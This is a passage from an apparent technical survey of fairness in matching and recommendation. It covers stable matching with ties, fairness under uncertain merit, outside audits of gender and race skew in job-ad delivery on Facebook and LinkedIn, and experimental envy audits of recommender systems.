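Graded distances cause problems even when the hospitals' preferences are fair. Suppose doctors i and j are at distance 1/3 and both prefer hospital A to B. Hospital A's committee prefers i with probability 2/3 and j with probability 1/3, perhaps because its preference depends on who attends the meeting. These preferences are fair because the two probabilities differ by no more than the distance between the doctors.

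Under PIIF, the doctors' chances of getting A may also differ by at most 1/3, so i's chance, p, is at most 2/3. If the lottery is independent of the committee's view, A gets the doctor it prefers with probability

⅔ · p + ⅓ · (1 − p) ≤ ⅔ · ⅔ + ⅓ · ⅓ = 5/9

If A instead always took i, this probability would be 2/3. Both A and i would like that arrangement, so they have a reason to reject every fair lottery. Restricting hospitals to fair counteroffers removes this objection, but Karni and colleagues proved that round-by-round algorithms can still fail when distances are graded.

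The 5/9 figure depends on the lottery being independent of the committee's view. If the match were made after the committee decided, A would always get the doctor it preferred, and i would still get A only two thirds of the time. It is an open question whether one can always find a fair and stable lottery by drawing the hospitals' rankings first.

### When merit is uncertain

Hospitals may treat two doctors as equals only because they can't tell who is better. *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty* (Devic, Kempe and colleagues, 2023) bases fairness on this uncertainty, without using a similarity metric.

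Devic and colleagues consider preference-informed individual fairness (PIIF) too weak when places are scarce. Suppose two equally good applicants want different jobs. Both could get their first choice, but PIIF also allows a coin toss that gives both their second choice half the time. Devic and colleagues think a qualification should entitle people to what they want, given everyone else's qualifications and wishes, and not only to the same treatment as similar people.

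They start from two axioms:

- If everyone's merit is known and there are no ties, nobody should lose a place they want to someone with less merit for it.
- If merit is uncertain, nobody should do worse because of the uncertainty.

By the first axiom, a fair matching is simply a stable one in which each place ranks people by merit. To apply the second, imagine drawing everyone's merits from the probabilities that the evidence supports, then running Gale-Shapley with the applicants proposing. Let ℓ(x, k) be the probability that person x gets one of their top k choices. A lottery is fair at level φ, a number from 0 to 1, if for every x and k

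x's chance of one of their top k choices ≥ φ · ℓ(x, k)

For example, suppose two people want the same job and, based on the evidence, the first has a 55% chance of being the better candidate. At φ = 1, the first gets the job with probability 0.55 and the second with probability 0.45. An employer that always hired whoever looked better would give the second person no chance.

A linear program then finds the fair lottery that is best for the organizer. If μ(x, y) is what the organizer gains by giving place y to person x, and p(x, y) is the probability of doing so, the program maximizes

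Σ μ(x, y) · p(x, y)

subject to the fairness inequalities, with one place for each person and one person for each place. There are no comparisons between pairs of people, so 200 people and 200 places require only 40,000 unknowns. The PIIF program would need about 16 million.

The benchmark chances are harder to obtain. Simulation can estimate them, but it may miss someone who deserves their first choice only once in 10,000 draws, and the program could give that person no chance of getting it. Devic and colleagues avoid this by slightly raising everyone's estimated chances of good places and rescaling. For 200 people, their worst-case formulas still require about 96 million simulated matchings to ensure, with 99.5% confidence, that everyone keeps about 91% of each benchmark chance.

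The experiment in *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty* used data on 200 users of the dating site Libimseti. It compared the program with a mixture that runs Gale-Shapley on randomly drawn merits with probability φ and otherwise uses the organizer's favorite matching. The program produced more utility for the organizer at every level of fairness above 0, including full fairness. This is possible partly because Gale-Shapley can leave two people with each other's favorite place when a swap would create a blocking pair with a third person. The program allows the swap because it doesn't require stability.

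The experiment shows that fairness in this sense can disadvantage the organizer less than expected, but it does not show that the merit estimates are right. If the estimates underrate a group, its members' entitlements will be too small. *Improving Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty* raises another objection, that the guarantee protects only one side of the market, and proposes axioms for both sides.

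Aziz, Biró and colleagues (2016), in *Stable Matching with Uncertain Linear Preferences*, looked instead for the matching most likely to be stable. This suits an organizer worried that participants will make private arrangements. But without a lottery, when two equal candidates want the same place, one of them has no chance of getting it.

#### Equal, or impossible to tell apart?

The two approaches conflict in the example with i1, i2 and j. Suppose that i1 and i2 count as equals only because each is equally likely to be the better one. Drawing merits and running Gale-Shapley then gives the lottery that violated PIIF, but that lottery is fully fair according to Devic and colleagues. i1 doesn't get A, whichever of the two turns out to be better.

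The repaired lottery also fails their criterion. Doctor i2 is entitled to a 50% chance of A and gets none, so the lottery isn't fair at any level above 0. No lottery here satisfies both PIIF and full fairness under uncertainty. Full fairness guarantees all three doctors one of their top two choices, so i1 must take B, which nobody else ranks in their top two. Giving A to i2 would then violate PIIF.

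A designer therefore has to decide why the two doctors are equal. If nothing that distinguishes them may count under the rules, PIIF is the better criterion, and i1 can complain. If one of them is better for A but the hospital doesn't know which, the entitlement approach makes more sense.

### Envy based on merit

*Fairness and Efficiency in Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Jain, Jha and Solanki, 2025) uses grades directly to judge whether teaching assistants are assigned to courses fairly. One assistant has **merit-based envy** of another if they would prefer the other's course and their grade in it is at least as high as the other's. This criterion avoids the main problem with envy-freeness, because an assistant has no valid complaint when the course they want goes to someone with a higher grade in it. It also doesn't require judging how much better one grade is than another.

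But it doesn't allow lotteries. If two assistants with the same grade want the only place on a course, one of them will always have a valid complaint.

Jain and colleagues also require every course to fill its places with assistants whose average rating by the instructor reaches a threshold. Finding such an assignment is computationally hard even with two courses. In their proof, all the assistants have the same grades and like both courses equally, so the difficulty comes from satisfying both instructors, not from envy. Satisfying both is like splitting a list of numbers into two equally long lists with the same sum. The problem becomes manageable if the numbers of courses and places are small and fixed, or if no two assistants have the same grade in a course and instructors use at most two positive ratings.

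Lotteries can also handle ties in larger markets. *Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (2026) covers markets in which participants can take several partners, subject to certain limits on the combinations. It proves that stable lotteries exist in these markets and that the organizer needs to know only how each participant ranks individual partners, with ties allowed. Every matching that such a lottery can select is stable.

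### Before using a standard algorithm

A designer should first find out how the hospitals produced their rankings. Gale-Shapley uses those rankings unchanged, so if hospitals rank parents below equally qualified doctors without children, the matching will reproduce that bias.

Ties can cause unfairness even when the rankings are fair. The designer can run the algorithm 1,000 times with new random tie-breaks and count how often each doctor gets each hospital, which estimates the chances to within about 3 percentage points. The designer should then compare every pair of equals on their chances of getting one of their own top choices. In the example above, i1 would get A 0% of the time and i2 about 50%. A single run can't reveal this gap, because i1 could simply have been unlucky. Giving each doctor one lottery number for all hospitals wouldn't remove the gap, since only A's tie affects the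 result.

The designer should also ask whether stability is necessary. A university that controls all its interview rooms and schedules can prevent private arrangements, so it could use the PIIF program with a limit on each employer's slots. It is harder to stop independent hospitals from making such arrangements.

Finally, doctors need a reason to report their preferences honestly. In ordinary Gale-Shapley with strict rankings, no doctor can gain by lying when doctors propose. Karni and colleagues left open whether this holds for their algorithms, but the example shows that it can fail when doctors propose. If i2 is honest, the repaired algorithm sends i2 to C. If i2 falsely ranks B above C, i1 and i2 each have an equal chance of getting A or B, while j keeps C. If A is worth 1 to i2 and B is worth 0, i2 gains by lying whenever C is worth less than 0.5. The result looks fair and stable according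 to the submitted rankings, but half the time i2 is at B even though i2 and C would both prefer to be matched with each other.

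## Auditing from outside: separating discrimination from differing interests

The organizer of a matching knows how everyone ranked their options, but an outsider who suspects an advertising platform of discrimination can see neither the users' preferences nor the platform's code. However, anyone can buy an advertisement, and platforms report to advertisers roughly who saw it, by characteristics such as gender, age or location.

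A **parity audit** uses such figures to compare how often groups receive an outcome, without asking who wanted it. Suppose that twice as many men as women see a job advertisement. There are four likely causes:

- The advertiser may have chosen targeting options that favor men.
- Other advertisers may pay more to reach women, so the same budget reaches fewer of them.
- The platform may predict that men are more likely to click.
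- Fewer women may be interested in the job.

Auditors can rule out the first cause by buying the advertisement themselves and asking for a broad audience. The other three are harder to separate.

### Same audience, different advertisement

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements without targeting either gender. They first tested the effect of competition between advertisers by running identical advertisements with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach and an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions for them. A small budget can therefore skew an audience even when the advertisement's content has no effect.

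They then fixed the budget and varied the content. Advertisements for 11 kinds of job ran at the same time for the same users, so all of them faced the same rival bids. Competition therefore couldn't explain why one reached more women than another. Yet the audience for lumber jobs was 90% male and 72% white in the most extreme cases, while the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. (Facebook doesn't report race. Ali and colleagues uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of North Carolina and Black voters from others, and inferred each viewer's race from their location.)

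This leaves the platform's predictions and the users' interests. The predictions clearly affected who saw the ads, but they may have been accurate. When Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop. They accept that the system could be working as intended if tastes differ that much.

One of their tests separates the software's predictions from the viewers' interests. They took pictures that stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent. People saw only a white square, but software could still read the picture. The headline, text and link were always the same. Among all adult US users, men made up about 60% of the audience for the hidden masculine pictures and about 45% for the hidden feminine ones. Viewers couldn't have preferred one white square to another, so their interests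 can't explain this gap. The test doesn't show how much of the gap in the job advertisements has the same cause.

### Jobs that need the same qualifications

US law lets employers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, so a platform could argue that a skewed audience merely reflects who is qualified. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to answer this argument. They advertised pairs of real jobs that need similar qualifications but have different shares of women in the existing workforce:

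| Work | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers | Instacart: over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all employees | Netflix: 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in car dealerships generally | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewelry stores generally |

Both advertisements in a pair ran at the same time for the same audience. If a platform considered only qualifications, women should make up about the same share of the views of each. To test this, let s₁ and s₂ be the two shares, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of views, and s the share of women in all the views together:

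Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

If the true shares are equal, Z falls outside ±1.96 by chance only 5% of the time. In one run on LinkedIn, women accounted for 233 of 474 views (49.2%) of the Domino's advertisement and 232 of 426 views (54.5%) of the Instacart one, counting only views for which the auditors could infer gender. The absolute value of Z is about 1.6, so the difference is not significant.

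Imana and colleagues ran each pair on three audiences. On Facebook the difference was significant in all nine runs, and it always matched the skew of the existing workforce. On LinkedIn it was significant in only one run, and barely so. LinkedIn may still deliver job advertisements unevenly, because the test could have missed smaller gaps. In the Domino's run, a gap had to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be significant.

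For these advertisements, Imana and colleagues asked each platform to find likely applicants. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but stayed significant in seven of nine runs. The advertiser's choice of objective therefore explains only part of the skew.

Pairing jobs removes one justification for the gap, but it doesn't show who wanted which job. Imana and colleagues chose these jobs because men and women hold them at different rates, and differing tastes and past discrimination are both possible reasons for that. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test preference-informed individual fairness because they lacked users' profiles and interests.

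Suppose that 100 women and 100 men are equally qualified, and each sees one of two job advertisements. Sixty women and 40 men see the first, and everyone else sees the second. An auditor would find this 20-point gap even if everyone saw the advertisement they prefer and so envied nobody. The gap would be the same if everyone saw the one they like less and envied all those who saw the other. Even if each advertisement reached equal numbers of women and men, everyone could still have seen the one they like less.

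A paired audit also doesn't settle whether the platform satisfies individual fairness. Even if the same qualifications suit both jobs, the women in the audience may have more or less experience than the men. If a woman and a man are at distance 0.3 for delivery work, individual fairness lets the platform show her one advertisement 30 percentage points more often than him and the other 30 percentage points less often. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, point out that such audits give researchers very little control over the qualifications of the people who see the advertisements.

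### A relevance score is not a wish

Global Witness, a campaign group, advertised real jobs on Facebook in the UK in 2021 without targeting either gender. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the advertisement for mechanics and 75% for pilots, while women made up 95% for nursery nurses and 77% for psychologists. Higher prices for reaching women can't by themselves explain this pattern, because they would make the audience for every advertisement more male.

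The group repeated the experiment in the Netherlands, France and four other countries. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that it asked for users likely to click, and its only other requirement was that they be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. Across the six countries, Ekklesia reports, men saw 90.9% of the advertisements for mechanics and women saw 78.6% of those for preschool teachers. The skew varied by country. In India, women were only 39% of those who saw the psychologist job, according to a CNN article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Local tastes or local stereotypes could explain such differences. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later accepted the research as grounds for presuming indirect discrimination, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

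Facebook replied to the British findings that it tries to show people advertisements "they will be most interested in". That sounds like a defense based on preferences. But the platform doesn't ask people what they want. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how Meta, Facebook's owner, ranks the advertisements competing for a user:

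total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is usually the predicted chance of a click. Even if the predictions are correct on average for each group, using them can turn a modest difference in interests into an extreme difference in treatment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 25 of 1,000 women would like a job as a mechanic, and these are the people who click on the advertisement. A platform that can distinguish users only by gender predicts click rates of 10% for men and 2.5% for women. If the employer can afford 1,000 views, the platform gets the most clicks by showing the advertisement only to men.

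The audience is then entirely male, although a fifth of the people who want the job are women. The platform shows the advertisement to 900 men who don't want it and to none of the 25 women who do. Facebook knows much more than people's gender, so its errors should be less extreme, but the same thing can happen with any group whose members it can't tell apart. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, an advertisement for truck drivers reached 4,864 men and 386 women, but we can't infer that women make up only 7% of the people who would like to drive a truck.

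The score is also hard to trust because Facebook predicts relevance before anyone has reacted. When Ali and colleagues swapped the pictures in two running advertisements, the gender balance of the audiences reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked. They also note that users could remove some of the interests Facebook had inferred, but could not correct a prediction that they were *not* interested in something, such as lumber work.

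### Identical job seekers

Auditors have better control on job boards, where they can create fictitious job seekers. Zhang and Kuhn set up pairs of profiles that were identical except for gender and a name to match it, on China's four largest boards. Both job seekers in a pair looked for work in the same industry, occupation and city.

The jobs shown to the male and female profiles overlapped by 87.6%. On average, the jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less, required 0.9% less experience and more often mentioned traits such as patience. These gaps were present before either profile had clicked on anything, so the job boards must have used gender directly, which is legal in China.

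This is about as close as an outsider can come to testing individual fairness. If gender is irrelevant to the task, the two profiles are at distance 0 and should have the same chance of seeing each job. The boards violated that condition slightly.

The job boards had no evidence that the woman in a pair wanted different work from the man, though they may have relied on what women want on average. But the job seekers were fictitious and had no preferences, so the experiment can't show whether anyone would have envied anyone else. Some of the jobs shown only to women offered flexible hours and parental leave, which a real job seeker of either gender might prefer to slightly higher pay.

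Zhang and Kuhn then had the profiles apply to the top ten jobs that each board recommended, whatever these were. The gap in stereotypically female content grew over the following weeks. The applications did not reflect any preference, yet they seem to have made the recommendations more stereotyped. An analyst who later treated such applications as evidence of what women want would partly be measuring what the boards had shown them.

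### When platforms aim for parity

In 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination case with the US Justice Department and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements. Court oversight of the system was due to run until June 27, 2026. Meta has extended the system to employment and credit advertisements.

The system compares the gender mix of an advertisement's views with the gender mix of all advertisement views over the previous 30 days by users eligible to see it, and does the same for estimated race. Meta defines variance as the total variation distance between the two mixes. If women account for 60% of an advertisement's views but 50% of all views, the variance is 0.1. When the variance is too high, the system adjusts the advertiser's bids to reach more of one group or less of another.

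Imana and colleagues tested the system in 2025 by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements. They labeled one advertisement in each pair as housing to switch the system on. Variance by race was above 0.1 in all 18 pairs without the system and below 0.1 in all 18 with it. But when they labeled a hair product advertisement as employment or credit instead, 55–60% of its views still came from Black users, compared with 43–44% under the housing label and 60–65% with no label.

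With the system on, the advertisements across all the pairs also reached 9.8% fewer people, and each person cost 12% more to reach. In four of six tests with the hair product, both groups being compared saw its advertisement less. The settlement doesn't forbid this. It also counts views instead of people, so showing a job advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality.

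The hair product shows that a parity target doesn't account for preferences. Imana and colleagues chose it because they expected Facebook to show its ad mostly to Black women. If Black women are more likely to want the product, the system shifted the ad away from the people who would have valued it most. A parity auditor would record the same improvement as when the system shows people homes they wanted but would otherwise never have seen.

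Advertisers can also aim for parity themselves. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that used Google Search to advertise help for people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach equal numbers of men and women, but its advertisements consistently reached more men. Dividing the budget among separate campaigns for different groups reduced the skew. This approach kept people of unknown gender in the audience and cost less than targeting only people identified as men or women.

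People of unknown gender also make a parity audit less certain. If 500 views come from men, 300 from women and 200 from people whose gender Google can't infer, men account for 62.5% of the views where gender is known, but their true share of all views could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. Meta's system leaves views from people of unknown gender out of its calculation.

The agency chose its target because women had long been underrepresented among the state's business owners, and it didn't want its advertising to widen that gap. That is a sensible reason to aim for parity, since people can't want a grant they don't know about. But the results don't show whether the women who saw the advertisements were glad to see them.

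### Many groups, few queries

An audit that compares only men with women may miss a larger gap between, say, married immigrant women and single men born in the country. Twelve such groups give 66 pairs to compare. Estimating each group's rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,070 people per group, or nearly 13,000 in total.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, developed a method that can need far fewer. It estimates the largest difference between any two groups' average decisions:

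μ = the largest value of (average decision in group i − average decision in group j)

The auditor starts with a pool of profiles that represents the population and an assumption about the kinds of rule the system might use. The auditor then chooses the comparisons between members of different groups that would be most informative, rather than testing profiles at random. Since μ has a direction, the result also shows which group the system favors.

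The savings depend on what Ajarra and Basu call the **inter-group star number**, which is roughly the number of comparisons that could each contain a difference no other comparison would reveal. Suppose this number is 20, a related measure of complexity is 10, and the auditor wants 95% confidence. Leaving out a constant factor, halving the permitted error from 1% to 0.5% raises the limit on queries from about 186 to 210. The size of the pool, which a less selective auditor would have to test in full, doubles from 1,439 to 2,877. If the star number is very large, Ajarra and Basu's lower bound shows that no method can save nearly as much.

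A company could also recognize the auditor and give false answers that make it look fair. A second version of the method still works if the chance of a false answer is below one half.

The method requires the auditor to submit profiles and see the decisions about them. That could work on a job board, or for a regulator with access to a lender's software, but an ordinary advertiser on Facebook sees only totals. Like multicalibration, the method can find problems that don't show up in broad averages. But μ still measures parity, and dividing people into more groups doesn't show what any of them want.

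### A checklist for outside auditors

An outside auditor who finds a gap may conclude that

- the groups saw the advertisement at different rates, within the margin of error and among people whose group is known
- targeting didn't cause the gap, if the auditor chose a balanced audience and no other targeting
- competition didn't cause the difference between two advertisements, if both had the same budget, audience and schedule
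- differences in qualifications don't explain it, if both jobs need the same ones
- the platform's treatment of the content contributed to it, if all of these conditions hold

None of this establishes that anyone received something they wanted less than what another person got. To test the criteria for individuals, the auditor needs further data:

| Criterion | About the people | About the platform |
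|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness (IF) | The distance between each pair | Each person's chance of seeing each advertisement |
| Envy-freeness (EF) | Each person's preferences | Each person's chance of seeing each advertisement |
| Preference-informed individual fairness (PIIF) | Distances and preferences | The same chances, and the full list of advertisements the platform could have shown |

Group totals can't replace these chances, and neither can a record of the one advertisement each person happened to see. Individual fairness allows one shortcut. If the auditor can show that two groups have the same distribution under the metric, then by the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, a gap between their average chances proves a violation.

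An auditor can also estimate the chances by creating many copies of the same profile, if the platform allows it. But preferences have to come from real users, and an advertiser doesn't know who saw the advertisement, let alone who would have wanted to see it.

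## Auditing from inside: testing for envy by experiment

A platform, unlike an outside auditor, can show one user what it would have shown another and record how the first user responds. An **envy audit** does this to find out whether people would be better off, by their own standards, with what others receive. If nobody would, then nobody has grounds for envy, even if the groups saw very different things.

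### Why existing data are not enough

Platforms already estimate how much each user would like each item, so they could calculate envy without an experiment. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) lists the usual formulas. User m's envy of user n is

max(u_m(π(n)) − u_m(π(m)), 0)

One can average this over all pairs, average each user's largest envy, or count the users whose largest envy exceeds some tolerance ε.

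The source of the utilities is a problem. In *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022), giving every customer the items with their highest preference scores necessarily produced zero envy, because the paper used the same scores to choose the items and to estimate how much customers liked them.

Records of past behavior aren't enough to measure envy, because they cover only what people saw. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) concludes that envy based on true preferences is hard to measure without an experiment. The experiment has to show users recommendations they would otherwise have missed.

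### Swapping recommendations

*Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) presents an audit that tests for envy by experiment. Sam Corbett-Davies and Nicolas Usunier were then at Meta AI, and Virginie Do had a joint position there and at a university in Paris.

When user m searches for something or finishes a song, the auditor shows m either m's usual recommendation or the one that user n would have received in the same situation. m's response gets a score from 0 to 1, for example 1 if m plays the recommended song and 0 if not. The utility u_m(π(n)) is the average score that n's recommendations would get from m.

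The algorithm, OCEF (Online Certification of Envy-Freeness), tests one user against a list of others:

1. Pick another user from the list.
2. Show m that user's recommendation. Show m's own instead if the estimate for m's own is less precise than the best estimate for anyone on the list, or if the performance floor described below requires it.
3. Record the response and update the confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true average.
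4. Remove other users from the list if the top of their interval is no more than ε above the bottom of the interval for m's own recommendations.
5. Stop with "envy" if the bottom of anyone's interval is above the top of the interval for m's own. Stop with "no envy beyond ε" if the list is empty. Otherwise, start again.

For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and the interval for m's own recommendations is 0.50 to 0.54:

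| Other user | Interval | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 to 0.53 | A leaves the list, because 0.53 is below 0.55 |
| B | 0.51 to 0.58 | B stays on the list |
| C | 0.56 to 0.62 | The test stops with "envy", because 0.56 is above 0.54 |

If m really prefers someone else's recommendations by 0.03, both verdicts are correct, since m does feel envy but not beyond ε. This overlap keeps the test from running forever. The auditor only has to show that the true difference, Δ, is above 0 or below ε. The margins are Δ and ε − Δ, which add up to ε, so the larger is always at least ε/2. The number of recommendations the test needs grows roughly with the inverse square of that larger margin.

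The **performance floor** protects the user during the test. At every point, the average utility of the recommendations m has seen must be at least 1 − α times that of m's own recommendations. If m's own are worth 0.6 on average and α is 0.05, the floor is 0.57. If other users' recommendations are worth only 0.3, at most one in ten of those m sees can come from other users. The auditor doesn't know these values in advance, so OCEF estimates them cautiously and shows m's own recommendations whenever showing another user's might push the average below the floor.

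Do and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the verdict is correct and the floor holds throughout. But the floor applies only to the average, so m may still see some terrible recommendations.

### Why 41 users and 75 comparisons are enough

Comparing 2,000 users with one another would take almost four million comparisons. A second algorithm, AUDIT, avoids this by testing a random sample of users against a random sample of others. In exchange, it allows two kinds of exception:

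- A user may envy up to a share γ of the other users by more than ε.
- Up to a share λ of users may envy more people than that.

Do and colleagues set ε = δ = 0.05 and λ = γ = 0.1. They split the permitted 5% chance of error equally among three possible mistakes: sampling the wrong users, comparing them with the wrong people, and misjudging their responses.

Suppose more than a tenth of all users envy too many people. The chance that a random sample of M users includes none of them is at most

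(1 − λ)^M ≤ e^(−λM)

This must be no more than δ/3, so

M ≥ ln(3/δ) / λ = ln(60) / 0.1 ≈ 40.9

The auditor therefore needs 41 users.

Now suppose one of the 41 envies more than a tenth of the other users. The chance that K randomly chosen others include none of the people this user envies is at most (1 − γ)^K. To keep the total chance of this mistake below δ/3 for all 41 users, it must be no more than δ/(3 · 41) for each, so

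K ≥ ln(3 · 41/δ) / ln(1/(1 − γ)) = ln(2,460) / ln(1/0.9) ≈ 74.1

That makes 75 comparisons per user, or 3,075 in total. These numbers don't depend on how many users the platform has, but they do depend heavily on the permitted exceptions. Lowering λ and γ to 1% would require 410 users and 1,006 comparisons per user.

If the system passes, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 90% of users envy no more than 10% of the others by more than 0.05. On a platform with a million users, this leaves up to 100,000 people without a guarantee. A minority making up 5% of users could envy everyone else, and a sample of 41 would include none of its members 12% of the time. An auditor worried about a particular minority can get the same guarantee for 90% of its members by drawing 41 users from it.

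A failure means only that at least one user prefers someone else's recommendations, perhaps by very little. The auditor would have to test more users to find out how common envy is.

### What the simulations found

Do and colleagues tested their ideas on listening histories from about 1,900 users of the music site Last.fm and film ratings from 2,000 users of MovieLens. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each user would like each of 2,500 artists or films, and treated the estimates as the users' true preferences instead of showing swapped recommendations to real people.

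They first compared envy-freeness with a standard that requires every user to be equally satisfied. The table shows what happened when they imposed a strong penalty for unequal utility. Average envy is each user's largest envy, averaged over all users.

| | Last.fm, no penalty | Last.fm, penalty | MovieLens, no penalty | MovieLens, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 1,726 | 1,552 | 1,761 | 1,671 |
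| Average envy | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Users with envy above 0.05 | 0% | 61% | 0% | 13% |

The penalty reduced total utility by 10% on Last.fm and 5% on MovieLens. Some users are easier to please than others, and the simplest way to make everyone equally satisfied is to give the easily pleased users worse recommendations. That doesn't help anyone else, and the users who lose out may then prefer what others get.

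Rules meant to be fair to suppliers can also cause envy. Do and colleagues give an example with two users and two categories of items, which could be songs from two record labels:

| | Label 1, song A | Label 1, song B | Label 2, song C | Label 2, song D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to user 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Worth to user 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose each label must get a share of a user's recommendations in proportion to how much the user likes its songs overall. For user 1, the totals are 1 and 1.5, so the labels get 40% and 60%. The service fills these shares with the user's favorite song from each label, which gives user 1 a utility of 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.88. User 2 gets song A 60% of the time and song C 40%, which is also worth 0.88. Each would get 0.92 from the other's recommendations, so both would gain by swapping. If the labels had the same fixed shares for every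 user, the service could give each user their favorite songs within those shares, and nobody would feel envy.

Envy can also arise because a model is too simple. The simulated recommender described each user and item with a list of numbers. With only one number, it recommended the same popular items to everyone, so there was no envy. With a few more, it began to tailor its recommendations but estimated some users' tastes poorly, and envy appeared. With many more, it captured people's tastes well and envy fell.

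A service can therefore pass the audit without being good, so envy-freeness needs a separate welfare floor. Do and colleagues didn't test whether each user gets the best possible recommendations, because there are too many possibilities. With just 10 items and 10 situations, there are 10 billion ways to choose an item for each situation.

Finally, they ran the audit itself on a recommender with no envy and on one that caused envy by favoring its top-scoring items more strongly. The audit made users of the first recommender slightly worse off, and a looser performance floor increased the loss. It made the envious users of the second better off, because some of the swapped recommendations suited them better than their own.

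In three of four smaller simulations, the audit was shortest with a moderately strict floor. Showing users more of their own recommendations improved the estimate of what those were worth, which helped with every comparison. When the floor was very strict, the auditor learned too slowly about other users' recommendations.

### Allowing for similarity

Do and colleagues' audit doesn't use a similarity metric, so a job site would fail if an unqualified user envied a qualified one. The following adaptation is a derivation from their algorithm and not a published method. It allows m to envy n by up to the distance d(m, n):

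- Remove n from the list if the top of n's interval is no more than d(m, n) + ε above the bottom of m's own.
- Stop with "violation" if the bottom of n's interval is more than d(m, n) above the top of m's own.

The auditor now has to show either that the true difference is above d(m, n) or that it is below d(m, n) + ε. These limits are still ε apart, so the true difference is at least ε/2 above the first or at least ε/2 below the second.

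This is a test of metric envy-freeness (MEF). Kim and colleagues proved that PIIF implies MEF when utilities are 1-Lipschitz, as average scores between 0 and 1 are. A violation of MEF therefore shows that PIIF fails, but passing the test doesn't prove that PIIF holds.

The same averages can sometimes establish that PIIF holds. Suppose we take n's allocation, keep a share 1 − d of it, and replace the rest with the item m likes least, which is worth w. PIIF permits this as an alternative because it moves at most d of the probability. Its utility to m is

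(1 − d) · u_m(π(n)) + d · w

If m's own recommendations are worth at least this much, m passes against n. A large catalog usually contains something worth nothing to m, so w is 0.

For example, suppose n's recommendations are worth 0.6 to m and the distance between them is 0.3:

| Worth of m's own recommendations | PIIF |
|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | Violated |
| From 0.30 up to 0.42 | Depends on the items |
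| 0.42 or more | Satisfied |

In the middle range, the averages aren't enough to determine whether m passes. Suppose m's own recommendations are worth 0.35. If n always gets an item worth 0.6 to m, the PIIF threshold is 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.42 and m fails. If n instead gets an item worth 1 to m with probability 0.6 and an item worth 0 otherwise, the threshold is 0.3 and m passes. To decide such cases, the auditor must estimate the utility of each item separately.

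The auditor should also draw the 75 comparison users from people close to m. If only 1% of users are similar to m, a random sample of 75 will include none of them 47% of the time, and the auditor may have nothing to check. If all distances are 0 or 1, drawing from people close to m means running the original audit within each cluster.

### Running the audit on real people

The simulations could run for as long as necessary, but real users have limited patience. Suppose user m likes someone else's recommendations exactly as much as their own. To rule out envy beyond 0.05, the auditor needs to know both averages to within about 0.025. With the settings for 41 users and 75 comparisons, Do and colleagues' formula for the intervals requires about 80,000 recommendations from each source if the auditor shows the sources equally often. Making all 75 comparisons would take about six million recommendations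 for a single user.

The auditor could accept a larger ε or pool the responses of many people. Do and colleagues describe a version for groups whose members have similar tastes and receive similar recommendations. By the same formula, auditing two groups of 10,000 users each takes about 44,000 swapped recommendations per group, or four or five per person. But if tastes vary within the groups, the average can hide people who are badly served.

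A large ε can make the test meaningless. If the score is 1 for a click and users click on only 3% of advertisements, nobody's estimated envy is likely to exceed an ε of 0.05, however bad the system is. The auditor needs either a much smaller ε, which makes the audit take longer, or a better measure of what people want.

#### Changing tastes

Do and colleagues assume that preferences and recommendations stay the same during the audit, which they consider reasonable if significant changes take weeks and the audit is short. But in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that preferences changed in less than half an hour. They had online workers read comics from five series and rate each comic from 1 to 9. Two groups saw the same number of comics from each series in a different order, and their average ratings for one series differed by 0.57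 points, about 7% of the scale. This is more than an ε of 0.05. An auditor should therefore randomize the order of recommendations and avoid showing the same thing repeatedly.

An envy audit based on clicks could also mistake curiosity about an unfamiliar feed for a lasting preference. In *Perspective-taking to Reduce Affective Polarization on Social Media* (Saveski, Gillani and colleagues, 2021), 1,611 Twitter users installed a browser extension that replaced their feed with one based on another user's account. They spent 29% more time on feeds from the opposite political side than on feeds from their own, and were 37% more likely to engage with the posts. Saveski and colleagues suggest that people may simply have been curious.

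#### Access without the platform's help

That experiment also shows that outsiders can swap feeds to some extent. However, Saveski and colleagues couldn't reproduce Twitter's ranking, so they showed posts from the accounts the other person followed, newest first, which isn't what the other person would have seen.

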